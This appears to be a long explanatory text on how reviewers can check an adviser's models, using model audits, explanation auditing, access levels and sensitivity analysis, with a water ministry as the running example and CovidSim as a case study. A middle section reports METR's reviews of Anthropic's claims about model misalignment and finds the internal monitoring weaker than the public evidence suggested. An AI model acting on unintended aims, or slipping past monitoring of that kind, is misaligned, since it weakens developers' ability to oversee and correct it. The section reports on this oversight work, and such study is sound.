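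The ministry can reduce deliberate opacity by contractually requiring the consultancy to hand over its rejected runs, but a contract can't make a neural network readable. In practice, deliberate opacity is hard to separate from the opacity of the model itself, since an adviser may pick a complicated model partly because reviewers will struggle with it.

### Restricting the model or auditing it

A suspicious ministry could insist on a model simple enough to read. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, work out when that is a good idea. In their set-up, an agent builds a prediction model that may have hundreds of inputs. The principal can understand only a short description of the model, a linear regression of its predictions on a few inputs. The principal therefore has two policies to choose from.

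- Restrict the agent to linear models that use only a few inputs. The description is then the whole model, and the principal can dictate every coefficient.
- Allow any model, but dictate the coefficients that the regression on the audited inputs must show.

Under the audit policy, an agent who wants to minimise squared prediction error will comply exactly on the audited inputs and please itself about everything else. The principal gets

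f(x) = x_S′β + r(x),

where x_S stands for the audited inputs, β for the coefficients the principal demands, and r for whatever remains of the agent's favourite model after the regression on those inputs.

The water ministry might face this choice with a model that predicts each district's shortage in millimetres from two yes-or-no inputs. Half the districts have sandy soil, 30 per cent get their water by canal, and the two are unrelated. The consultancy wants predictions that are right on average over all years, while the ministry wants them to be right in a drought, when canals run dry. Sandy soil adds 20 mm to the shortage in both their preferred models, but a canal reduces it by 10 mm in the consultancy's and adds 10 mm in the ministry's. The average shortage is the same in both models, and in both the effect of a canal is 8 mm higher on sandy soil than elsewhere.

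The ministry's loss is the average squared gap between the model it gets and the model it wants. An error in a coefficient adds to the loss the square of the error times the variance of the input. That variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for soil, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for canals and 0.25 × 0.21 = 0.0525 for the two combined.

| Policy | Calculation | Ministry's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, soil only | 10² × 0.21 + 8² × 0.0525 | 24.4 |
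| Simple model, canals only | 20² × 0.25 + 8² × 0.0525 | 103.4 |
| Complex model, no audit | 20² × 0.21 | 84 |
| Complex model, audit of soil | 20² × 0.21 | 84 |
| Complex model, audit of canals | 0 | 0 |

An audit meant to describe the whole model would focus on soil, because soil contributes 100 to the variance of the consultancy's predictions (20² × 0.25) and canals contribute only 21. That audit achieves nothing, since the two sides already agree about soil. The ministry would do better with the crude soil-only model. But auditing the canal coefficient, which looks minor in an overall description, removes the disagreement entirely.

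Blattner and colleagues prove the general rule. Write f_A for the agent's preferred model and f_P for the principal's. The audited complex model serves the principal better exactly when

min E[(f_A − f_P − x_S′β)²] < min E[(f_P − x_T′β)²],

where T is the set of inputs that the simple model may use, and each side takes the best possible β. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the audit misses. The right side is the part of the principal's ideal model that a simple model cannot express. Simplicity therefore wins when the disagreement is large and hard to describe, or when a simple model loses little. Otherwise the principal should allow complexity and choose the audited inputs to make the left side as small as possible, which means choosing the inputs that best explain the disagreement.

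Some conflicts of interest need no audit. Suppose the consultancy cares mostly about large farms and the ministry about smallholders, but they agree on what any given farm would lose. With plenty of data on smallholders, which a real consultancy might not have, a flexible model can predict losses accurately for both kinds of farm. The difference in priorities matters if the model is too simple to fit both, because its predictions then depend on which farms are given more weight.

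Blattner and colleagues tested the policies on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables per file. An unregulated lender would have been 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than applicants from ethnic and racial minorities. An audit designed to describe the whole scoring model reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and an audit targeted at group differences brought it close to zero. Restricting the lender to a very simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made its predictions of repayment considerably worse. The lender and regulator were simulated, but the result counts against the common view that a model has to be simple to be fair.

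The ministry should be careful about relying on this. It can target the audit only if it knows roughly where the conflict lies. A consultancy that profits from a larger projected shortage also has a reason to move a distortion from an audited input to an unaudited one. The theory leaves this out because its agent only wants predictions that are accurate by its own standard. The theory also assumes that the principal receives a true description of the model actually in use.

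Judging the adviser by results would avoid these difficulties but create others. An earlier draft by Blattner and colleagues describes a lender who, if punished only for bad outcomes, might turn away every risky applicant in case a recession comes. Results also do not distinguish a bad choice from bad luck, and the results of a water policy may never be clear enough to judge.

### Using errors to decide when to demand more

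If the ministry does not know where the conflict lies, it may be able to find it from the model's mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg propose that regulators look at the error profile, meaning how the errors are distributed across groups of people and types of mistake. A lopsided profile gives the regulator a reason to ask for more information, though it does not prove that the adviser has done anything wrong.

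Suppose the consultancy's model has predicted whether there would be a shortage in 1,000 past cases, each one district in one season, and got 100 of them wrong. An even split between false alarms and missed shortages would give no reason for suspicion. But if 90 of the errors were false alarms, most of the errors would help sell water meters. That may be innocent, because a missed shortage can ruin a harvest while a false alarm does much less harm, so a careful modeller with no meters to sell might accept the same imbalance.

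Cofone and Strandburg deal with this by requiring disclosure in stages. The adviser first discloses its error rates, which reveal nothing useful to competitors or to people hoping to cheat. If the rates show a strong asymmetry or a large difference between groups, the adviser is presumed to owe more disclosure unless it can explain the pattern. If the explanation is poor, a regulator or a court can order it to reveal more. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the information, which seems right when reviewers have three weeks and the adviser has had years.

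Advisers usually object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg accept that disclosure can reduce the reward for innovation, but they point out that it also lets other people build on the work. They add that an adviser can claim secrecy to protect itself from criticism. They recommend disclosing different things to different audiences. The ministry's reviewers could read the code under a confidentiality agreement, while farmers and rival consultancies see only a summary. They argue that in most cases an authority can require disclosure of the training data's characteristics and the key design parameters without harming innovation.

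The other common objection is gaming, where people use what they know about a model to get results they do not deserve. If farmers discover that allowances depend on last year's planted area, some will plant land they do not intend to harvest. Cofone and Strandburg do not count it as gaming when people respond by improving their real position. A farmer who repairs a leaking canal because leaks lower the allowance has done what the ministry wanted. They also cite research in which a transparent model can predict better than a secret one even though people respond strategically. Gaming is a reason to withhold some details from farmers, but not from reviewers, who have no allowance to gain.

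This approach suits a model that makes thousands of decisions about individuals, such as loans or job applications. A recommendation to cut allowances by a fifth has no error rate. Reviewers can calculate one for the shortage forecasts that support it, if the consultancy kept them, but a newly built model will have no past forecasts to check.

### Checking explanations from the outside

If the ministry adopted the policy and the consultancy's model decided which farms lose water, each farmer would get a letter with the decision and a local explanation. An adviser who controls both the model and the explanation tool can make explanations misleading, so suppose the farmers' union collects 10,000 letters and compares them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many letters the union would need.

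They describe a local explanation for a case x as a region R around x and a simple rule g that is supposed to match the model f inside R. The rule might be that every farm between 10 and 40 hectares, with sandy soil and a canal supply, gets a cut. If other farms in the region got no cut, the explanation is wrong about them. The local loss is the share of cases in the region where the rule and the model disagree:

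L(x) = P[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R ].

Averaging this over all farms would hide something important. An average of 10 per cent could mean that every explanation is slightly wrong, or that a tenth of them are worthless. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore have the auditor set a threshold γ for an acceptable local loss. The explainability loss is the share of cases whose explanation fails to meet it:

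L_γ = P[ L(x) ≥ γ ].

The last quantity is the locality, λ, the smallest share of all cases that any explanation's region contains. If an explanation covers only the farm it was written for, its local loss is zero, but the farmer learns nothing new from it. An explanation that covers every farm would have to replace the whole model.

#### How many cases an audit needs

The auditor receives n randomly drawn cases, each with its decision and explanation, and must estimate the explainability loss. The tolerance ε₁ allows a relative error in the threshold γ, and ε₂ allows an error in the share of bad explanations.

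Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a lower bound that holds for every possible method of auditing and nearly every distribution of cases. Let ε be the larger of the two tolerances. There is always some model and some set of explanations with locality λ for which an auditor with

n ≤ c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases gets the answer wrong at least a third of the time, where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. Both tolerances must be below 1/48, γ below 1/3 and λ below ε₂². When ε is small, the number of cases needed grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The explanations in the proof are very simple: each is a box in which every case is supposed to get the same decision.

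Locality matters because only cases inside a region can test its rule. An auditor cannot make up for having few cases in each region by combining weak evidence from many regions. The proof shows this by constructing models for which a handful of cases per region gives no information about how many explanations are bad.

The upper bound comes from a method that works. The auditor splits the cases into two halves and uses the second half to test the explanations in the first. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this takes at most

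1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases. If the union wants to detect explanations that are wrong for a tenth of their region, and accepts a margin of half that either way, then γ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 0.5. The second term becomes 400/λ, or roughly 400 cases inside each region. When every region holds a tenth of all farms, about 4,000 letters would do.

#### Why regions are so small

Suppose the model has 20 inputs, independent and spread evenly over their ranges, and each explanation covers half the range of every input. Half the range sounds generous. But a random farm falls inside the region only if it falls inside on all 20 inputs, and the probability of that is

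(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. With 10,000 letters, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that any other farm falls in a given region. The union could test around 95 of the explanations, mostly against a single farm each. To have 400 farms in each region it would need about 420 million letters. The constants in the proof of the lower bound are small, so the theorem does not itself demand anywhere near a million cases here at a tolerance of 0.01, but the direct count is discouraging enough.

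Making the regions larger does not help much. A region holding a tenth of all farms would have to cover 89 per cent of the range of each input, since 0.89²⁰ is about 0.1, so the explanation would hardly be local. The union would do much better if each explanation limited only the influential inputs. If there were six of those, each limited to half its range, a region would hold one farm in 64, and 10,000 letters would cover about 156 farms in it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors, a tool that looks for large boxes in which the decision stays mostly the same, can give explanations that people can audit for tabular data with few dimensions.

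Sometimes the shape of the model forces the regions to be tiny. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with three nested spheres in d dimensions. The model's output is no on the middle sphere and yes on the other two. An explanation consists of a region, which is a ball around a case, and a flat boundary between yes and no. For any case on the outer sphere, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of its region, or the region holds at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all cases. With 20 dimensions, that is about one in 1.2 billion. Accurate linear explanations of this model are therefore practically impossible to check from random cases, even though the model itself can be described in a sentence.

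#### What the result leaves open

The theorem does not cover SHAP, because a SHAP chart does not come with a region or a rule that an auditor could test. Passing the audit would not prove much, since an explanation can match the model closely and still mislead in some other way. The lower bound means that the auditor will fail for some model and some explanations, not for all of them.

The most important restriction is that the union cannot choose the cases. The ministry's reviewers, with black-box access, could take one explanation and run the model on 400 made-up farms inside its region. Checking 50 explanations this way takes 20,000 runs, which is feasible if the model is fast. The reviewers would need to know the region, and the made-up farms would have to resemble real ones, which is hard when the inputs are correlated. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can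 never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that the job needs an outside auditor with more access to the model.

Auditors who can choose their cases sometimes need very few. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies the narrower question of whether a model uses a particular input, such as an applicant's sex. For a linear model, one query can be enough if the reply includes a counterfactual explanation, which is the nearest case that would get the opposite decision. The difference between the two cases is proportional to the model's weights. If the nearest successful case to a rejected applicant differs in income and debt but not in sex, the weight on sex is zero.

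Decision trees took more queries, but not many. Yadav and colleagues audited trees with 188 to 1,158 nodes on income data, where the explanation for each prediction was the path the case followed through the tree. With these explanations, determining whether a tree used sex took an average of 9 to 11 queries. Changing sex at random and checking whether the prediction changed took 160 to 299. On credit data, the averages were 17 to 54 queries with explanations and 176 to 905 without. The averages with explanations were far below the theoretical worst case, in which the audit has to explore every node.

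These audits needed few queries because the auditor knew the type of model, asked one specific question and received honest answers. Yadav and colleagues note that if the owner uses a substitute model to answer every query, no auditor can detect it from the answers, so they suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, verifying Anchors explanations to within an error Δ takes around 1/Δ² queries, while ignoring them and testing the input directly takes around 1/Δ. At Δ = 0.01, that is 10,000 queries against 100, ignoring constant factors. Reviewers who distrust an adviser should therefore often test the model directly rather than verify its explanations.

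### What each level of access allows

Reviewers should therefore bargain over access before they start work. What they need depends on what they want to establish.

| Access | What reviewers can establish | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and assumptions that the adviser reports | Whether the documents describe the model correctly |
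| Queries | How the output responds to inputs that the reviewers choose | Whether the answers come from the model behind the recommendation |
| Code and data | Whether the program matches the documents and gives the reported results | Which other versions the adviser tried and dropped |
| Weights | How a machine-learning model behaves on any number of cases, and some of its internal computation | What was in the training data, and what the internal parts mean |
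| Staff | What the adviser tried, what it rejected and what its own experts doubt | Anything that the staff do not know or will not admit |

No single ranking of these kinds of access fits every system. A hydrological simulation has no learned weights to hand over, and reviewers may learn more about rejected runs from an hour with the engineer who built it than from a month with the code. Reviewers can also use one kind of access to check another. If the ministry's reviewers have queries and documents, they can submit the inputs behind a published figure and see whether the system returns the same figure. If they also have the code, they can run the calculation themselves instead of trusting the consultancy's server.

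Reviewers can find serious faults from documents and a little extra material. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of a report in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The ministry could likewise end up with a recommendation that is probably right but a report that does not contain enough evidence to support it.

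Weights and training data are harder to get but can make a larger difference, as they did in the experiment by Marks and colleagues, where teams searched for a hidden aim.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A more recent set of reviews shows what an outsider can learn from unpublished material. They concern Anthropic's claims about the safety of its own models, not advice to a government. But Anthropic was in much the same position as the consultancy, since it built the models, wrote the argument and decided which evidence to publish.

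Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long section on misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. One of these safeguards is monitoring how models behave inside the company.

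In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR using the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it, rather than because of the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

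The withheld examples changed the reviewers' opinion of one safeguard but not the overall conclusion. That change still matters a great deal, because if the risk is low due to good monitoring, it may stay low when the company builds a stronger model, but it may not if it is low because the models are weak. Someone who read only the public version would have had less reason to worry about the next model.

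Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, so they could not look for evidence that Anthropic had left out of both versions. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

Another part of the same report shows how a public statement can be defensible and still give the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions' estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from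 the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only if something depends on whether the number is below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

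For that review METR had far more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for just over eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Their work came to around 28 person-weeks, while the ministry's three reviewers have nine between them and do not work on site at the consultancy.

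METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Readers cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had also planned a check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but dropped it partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

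Giving a reviewer more access therefore creates a second principal-agent problem, between the reviewer and the public. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work. These precautions are sensible, but the public still has to take the main finding on trust.

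Anthropic keeps evidence private because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies do not make standard claims an auditor could simply confirm or reject. If the evidence stays private, other researchers cannot argue about how to interpret it, and safety standards depend on judgments they cannot examine. This objection is strongest where experts disagree about method. An outside auditor can confirm a meter reading in private without much loss, but other hydrologists should see the choice between two evapotranspiration equations.

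METR secured one useful term for its review of the automated-research section. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether any finding depended heavily on it. The water ministry could ask for the same right for its reviewers, along with a list of every model version the consultancy ran. It should ask before signing the contract, while the consultancy still wants the work.

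## Sensitivity analysis with hundreds of inputs

If the consultancy lets the ministry's reviewers run its water model, they can use sensitivity analysis, which systematically varies the uncertain inputs and measures how the projected shortage changes. It works with black-box access and does not rely on the adviser's explanation. But a model with several hundred inputs may need more runs than three reviewers can manage in three weeks, and the results depend on which inputs they vary and how far.

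### Sobol indices

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Choose an output, such as the projected shortage in a dry year, and the inputs to vary.
2. Give each input a range or a probability distribution, based on data or expert judgement. Irrigation efficiency might lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7.
3. Draw many random combinations of input values.
4. Run the model on each combination.
5. Apportion the variance of the output among the inputs.

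The shares in the last step are Sobol indices. Gugole, Coffeng and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies*, define two of them for each input Xᵢ. The first-order index measures what the input does by itself:

Sᵢ = Var[ E(Y | Xᵢ) ] / Var(Y).

Here E(Y | Xᵢ) is the average output when Xᵢ has a given value and all the other inputs vary. The total index also includes every interaction that involves the input:

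Tᵢ = 1 − Var[ E(Y | X₋ᵢ) ] / Var(Y),

where X₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except Xᵢ. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if somebody found out the exact value of every other input. If it is zero, reviewers can leave the input at any value in its range and stop worrying about it.

A small model shows why both indices are useful. Let y = x₁ + x₂·x₃, where the three inputs are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each input has a variance of 1/3, and the product x₂·x₃ has a variance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The variance of y is therefore 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9, of which x₁ contributes 75 per cent and the interaction between x₂ and x₃ contributes 25 per cent.

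| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.25 |

The total indices add up to 1.25 because x₂ and x₃ each get the whole of their interaction.

People who are short of time often vary one input at a time instead. They set every input to its central value, move one across its range, put it back and move the next. In this model the central values are all zero. Moving x₂ while x₃ is zero leaves y unchanged, and so does moving x₃ while x₂ is zero. An analyst would conclude that neither matters, although together they produce a quarter of the variance. Starting from x₃ = 0.5 would have revealed the effect of x₂, but an analyst can't know in advance which starting point to use.

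Sobol indices also depend on the range given to each input. If a better measurement halves the range of x₁, its variance falls from 1/3 to 1/12 and its share of the total from 75 to 43 per cent, even though the model is the same. An adviser can therefore make an awkward input look unimportant by giving it a narrow range. The reviewers should ask where each range came from before they read the ranking.

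The method also assumes that the inputs are independent. If they are correlated, some runs will use combinations of input values that never occur, as also happens with Kernel SHAP.

### How many runs it takes

In the standard method for estimating the indices, the analyst draws two random samples of N input combinations each. For each input, the analyst then copies the first sample and replaces only that input's values with those from the second. Comparing the model's outputs for the copy and the original isolates that input's effect. With d inputs, this takes N(d + 2) model runs, the number that *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) gives for estimating first-order and total indices together.

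With N = 1,000, a model with 19 inputs needs 21,000 runs and a model with 940 inputs needs 942,000. At one minute per run, that is about 15 days for the smaller model and 1.8 years for the larger one. Even N = 1,000 may be too small. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

Some designs need fewer runs. *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023) describes one that estimates every first-order and second-order index from 2N runs, however many inputs there are. It would find the interaction between x₂ and x₃, but not an interaction among three inputs. Estimating total indices with this design still takes more runs as the number of inputs grows.

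Analysts can also replace the model with an emulator, a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of model runs, and run the samples through that instead. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) advises using Sobol indices only if analysts can do very many runs, or enough to build an accurate emulator. A smooth emulator can miss a sudden change, such as a reservoir running dry, which may be what the ministry is worried about.

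Screening reduces computation by using a few runs to discard inputs that seem not to matter. Reviewers could divide 940 inputs into 47 groups of 20 and change all the inputs in a group together, which takes 48 runs including the starting point. If a group has no effect, they drop all 20 inputs. This is a mistake if the effects of two inputs in the group cancel out, or if an input only matters when something outside the group changes too.

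In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) audited Imperial College London's epidemic model with a more careful method, dimension-adaptive sampling. A full grid with three values for each of 19 inputs would have taken 3¹⁹ runs, about 1.2 billion. The adaptive method starts with every input at its central value and tries a few more values of each. It compares the model's output at these points with predictions from a polynomial fitted to the earlier runs. It then adds runs where the predictions were worst and repeats, so inputs that hardly matter get very few runs.

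This works well if the effective dimension is low, but it can miss interactions, as varying one input at a time does. The method tries two inputs together only after it has accepted each of them separately. In the model y = x₁ + x₂·x₃, with baseline values of zero, it would find that x₁ matters and that moving x₂ or x₃ alone produces no error. If it stops when the errors reach zero, it never tests x₂ and x₃ together. In real models, inputs that matter rarely have exactly zero effect on their own, but reviewers can guard against the problem by adding a few hundred fully random runs and checking the polynomial against them.

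### The CovidSim audit

In March 2020 the Imperial team published Report 9, which used CovidSim to compare ways of slowing the spread of COVID-19. The model simulates individuals who meet at home, school, university and work. Edeling and colleagues write that it played an important part in moving UK policy from herd immunity to suppression.

Many of the model's 940 inputs, including many vaccination settings, had no effect in the COVID-19 runs. Choosing among the rest took expert knowledge. Edeling and colleagues made their own selection, then consulted the model's developers, who gave reasons for including or excluding each input. They varied 60 inputs in at least one round of tests. After three exploratory rounds, they kept every input that the adaptive method had singled out at least once, which left 19. They gave each of these a range based on data or expert opinion and treated every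 value in the range as equally likely.

They then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, a seventh of the runs the standard estimator would need for 19 inputs. In both scenarios the government isolates cases, quarantines their households, and turns social distancing and school closures on and off based on the number of new intensive-care cases per week. R₀ is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune.

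| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases that turn measures on / off | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
| Variance due to the three leading inputs, acting singly | about 50% | about 67% |
| Variance due to all 19 inputs, acting singly | just under 80% | about 90% |
| Amplification of uncertainty | 3.13 | 1.99 |

The three leading inputs were the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before a case goes into isolation, and the latent period, during which an infected person cannot yet infect others. The latent period mattered most at the start of the epidemic, and only briefly. The other two depend on how people behave and on what the government does. This helps a minister because it narrows 940 inputs to three that people can discuss, two of which a government can influence.

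The amplification figure compares the relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) of the predictions with that of the inputs. Edeling and colleagues calculated an average relative spread of 0.195 for the inputs and a relative spread of 0.610 for predicted deaths in the stricter scenario, a ratio of about 3.13. A ratio of three does not prove that the model is bad. Multiplying 19 independent inputs, each with a relative spread of 0.195, would amplify the uncertainty about fivefold. Epidemics grow by multiplication, so a good model of one should probably amplify uncertainty too.

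A single run of the model doesn't show how widely its predictions vary with its inputs. For the stricter scenario, Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths. The current version of the model predicts 9,500, but the audit's average was nearly twice that, and its range included unlikely outcomes five or six times as high as the Report 9 figure. In the looser scenario, a single run reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while some runs with other plausible inputs reached that number in under 200 days.

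The input ranges probably explain part of the higher average. The default delay before isolation was one day, but the auditors varied it from half a day to three and a half days, averaging two. The longer delay may well be more realistic, but it is the auditors' judgement about one of the three inputs that matter most.

#### The match with observed deaths

Even these wide distributions did not fit the deaths the UK later recorded. The stricter scenario clearly predicted too few. The looser one did better, but the epidemic took off too slowly in both. Edeling and colleagues concluded that it must have started earlier than Report 9 assumed. A third scenario, with triggers of 238 and 46 cases estimated from hospital data, had the same problem.

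This is weaker evidence against Report 9 than it seems. Edeling and colleagues stress that Report 9 never claimed its settings would match the deaths of the following months. Its main message was that the country needed several measures at once, and it showed that doing nothing would be disastrous. The uncertainty the audit found was mostly in the direction of more deaths, so knowing about it in March 2020 would hardly have weakened the case for acting. But it could have mattered a great deal to anyone using the model to decide how many intensive-care beds to prepare.

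#### What the audit needed

Edeling and colleagues reproduced the results of Report 9 exactly with the original, closed-source program on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, but could not do so on a Linux machine. They did not look for the reason because nobody supported that version any longer, and they did most of their analysis on the newer open-source release. Other researchers had also reproduced the results. Still, a reviewer who ran the original program only on the Linux machine might have wrongly concluded that the published numbers were false.

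The audit depended heavily on the developers' help. The adaptive method could not have handled all 940 inputs, so 880 stayed fixed. The Imperial team was cooperative, and there is no sign that it steered the auditors away from anything. A consultancy that sells water meters might be less helpful. The ministry's reviewers could test the consultancy's list of unimportant inputs by holding the important inputs fixed and varying all the others together at random for 100 runs. If the projected shortage changes noticeably, at least one input on the list matters. They should repeat the test with the important inputs at other values, because an input may matter only in a drought.

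The audit appeared on 22 February 2021, according to CWI, the Dutch research institute where Edeling works. That was ten or eleven months too late to inform the policy decisions, which dated from March and April 2020. The audit took ten researchers and a supercomputer. CWI's announcement describes all 60 inputs as important, although the paper says only that the team varied them, so a minister who read the announcement would have got a slightly wrong idea of what the auditors had established.

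### Errors that no input can reveal

Edeling and colleagues write the model's prediction as

q = q(ξ, M, S),

where ξ stands for the inputs, M for the structure of the model and S for the scenario. Their 3,000 runs varied only ξ. The structure never changed, and they explored the scenario by trying a few versions of it. All their percentages are therefore shares of the uncertainty within one model and one scenario, and the total uncertainty is larger.

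Structural uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out or represents wrongly. COVID-19 spread widely in British hospitals and care homes, which CovidSim did not represent explicitly, and changing its 940 inputs could not have added them. Gugole and colleagues point out that varying a model's inputs cannot expose this kind of error, and that finding it requires independent observations or a comparison with other models.

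When experts can name the alternatives, reviewers can include some of the structural uncertainty in the analysis. Puy and colleagues did this for irrigation by adding an input that randomly picks one of the competing evapotranspiration equations in each run. The analyst can calculate a Sobol index for this input like any other. The input can only pick equations that somebody has already programmed, so this method would not have found the care homes.

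Scenario uncertainty concerns the conditions in which the model is meant to apply. For the water ministry, these include the future climate, crop prices and whether farmers drill wells when their allowance falls. Any of these may be hard to assign a probability. Reviewers can repeat the whole analysis for several scenarios and see whether the same inputs still matter most. In the CovidSim audit, the three most important inputs were the same in both scenarios, but the order of the less important ones changed.

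CovidSim, like many simulations, also contains chance events, such as who meets whom. Edeling and colleagues changed only the random seeds, the numbers that determine how these events turn out, and found that the results varied much less than when they changed the 19 inputs. They warn that chance could matter more for a disease with few cases.

#### Testing the recommendation

An input can have a large Sobol index and still not affect the decision. If uncertainty about next year's rainfall changes the projected shortage, but the recommendation is a cut of one fifth for every plausible rainfall value, the ministry does not need a better rainfall forecast. An input with a small index might matter more if the shortage is close to the threshold in the decision rule. The reviewers should therefore apply the rule to every run and count how often the recommendation changes.

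Gugole and colleagues did something similar for four ways of leaving lockdown, using a simplified model of a million people based on the Netherlands. They suggest counting a strategy as robust if the 95th percentile of an outcome, such as the peak number of intensive-care patients, stays below a critical limit. Dutch hospitals had coped with at most 109 COVID-19 patients in intensive care per million inhabitants. By this standard, a strategy with a better central forecast can be the worse choice if it is more likely to overwhelm the hospitals.

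Alternating lockdowns with periods of freedom kept intensive care within safe bounds for only a small set of input values. The other three strategies did so for a larger set. The most influential inputs were the public's willingness to follow the measures and the authorities' ability to trace infected people. A government can use these findings to decide where to spend money, which it might not be able to do with a ranking of inputs by their effect on total deaths.

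### Sensitivity auditing

Correct Sobol indices can still support a bad recommendation if the model was built to answer the wrong question. The statistician Andrea Saltelli and colleagues therefore propose sensitivity auditing, a checklist of seven rules that extends the review to the model's purpose and framing. Four of the rules raise more uncomfortable questions than the other three, which resemble ordinary good practice: finding the sensitive assumptions before critics do, being transparent, and analysing the uncertainty thoroughly.

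- Is the adviser using a large model to impress people when a simple one would do?
- Which assumptions did the modellers make without stating them?
- Has anyone understated the uncertainty of the inputs to keep the output from becoming uselessly vague?
- Is the model solving the right problem, or only the problem that one party cares about?

Puy and colleagues give an example of an unstated assumption that is directly relevant to the water ministry. Global hydrological models assume that farmers irrigate to optimise crop production and water use, but traditional irrigators often do not. Varying irrigation efficiency over any range will not reveal this mismatch, because the assumption is in the equations. A farmer could quickly point it out. Sensitivity auditing therefore includes people outside the modelling team, including those the policy affects.

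Puy and colleagues report that the irrigation parts of many global water models, despite their many equations, behave much like a linear regression on the irrigated area. The ministry's reviewers could fit such a regression in an afternoon and ask the consultancy what the rest of its model adds.

In *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing*, Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) argue that openness about the conditions attached to a model's results helps developers and users communicate. Users usually have far fewer ways to verify a model than its developers do. A checklist narrows this gap only if the adviser answers its questions honestly. It also produces no number, so two competent auditors can disagree about whether an assumption is reasonable, and the ministry will have to decide between them.

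### Whether more detail makes a model less certain

A consultancy criticized for leaving something out of its model will often offer to add it. Puy and colleagues tested how added detail affects uncertainty in three epidemic models. The simplest included immunity that fades over time, the next added vaccination, and the last added different vaccination strategies. The first two gave almost equally uncertain predictions, but the third's were clearly more uncertain, especially later in the epidemic, when the extra detail made it harder to identify the best timing for interventions.

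This fits the pattern in the artificial models, where extra inputs tended to add uncertainty. They did not necessarily do so if the interactions among them stayed limited, and models of quite different complexity sometimes had the same spread.

A narrower spread is not always better. A model that omits vaccination has no uncertainty about vaccines, but its narrow forecast may be wrong. Puy and colleagues accept that detail is useful for exploring how a system might behave. They object when users of detailed models ignore the added uncertainty and treat a precise-looking result as accurate. Their argument concerns models that have no data for training or testing, so it does not apply to the hurricane models.

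### Language models: repeating the question

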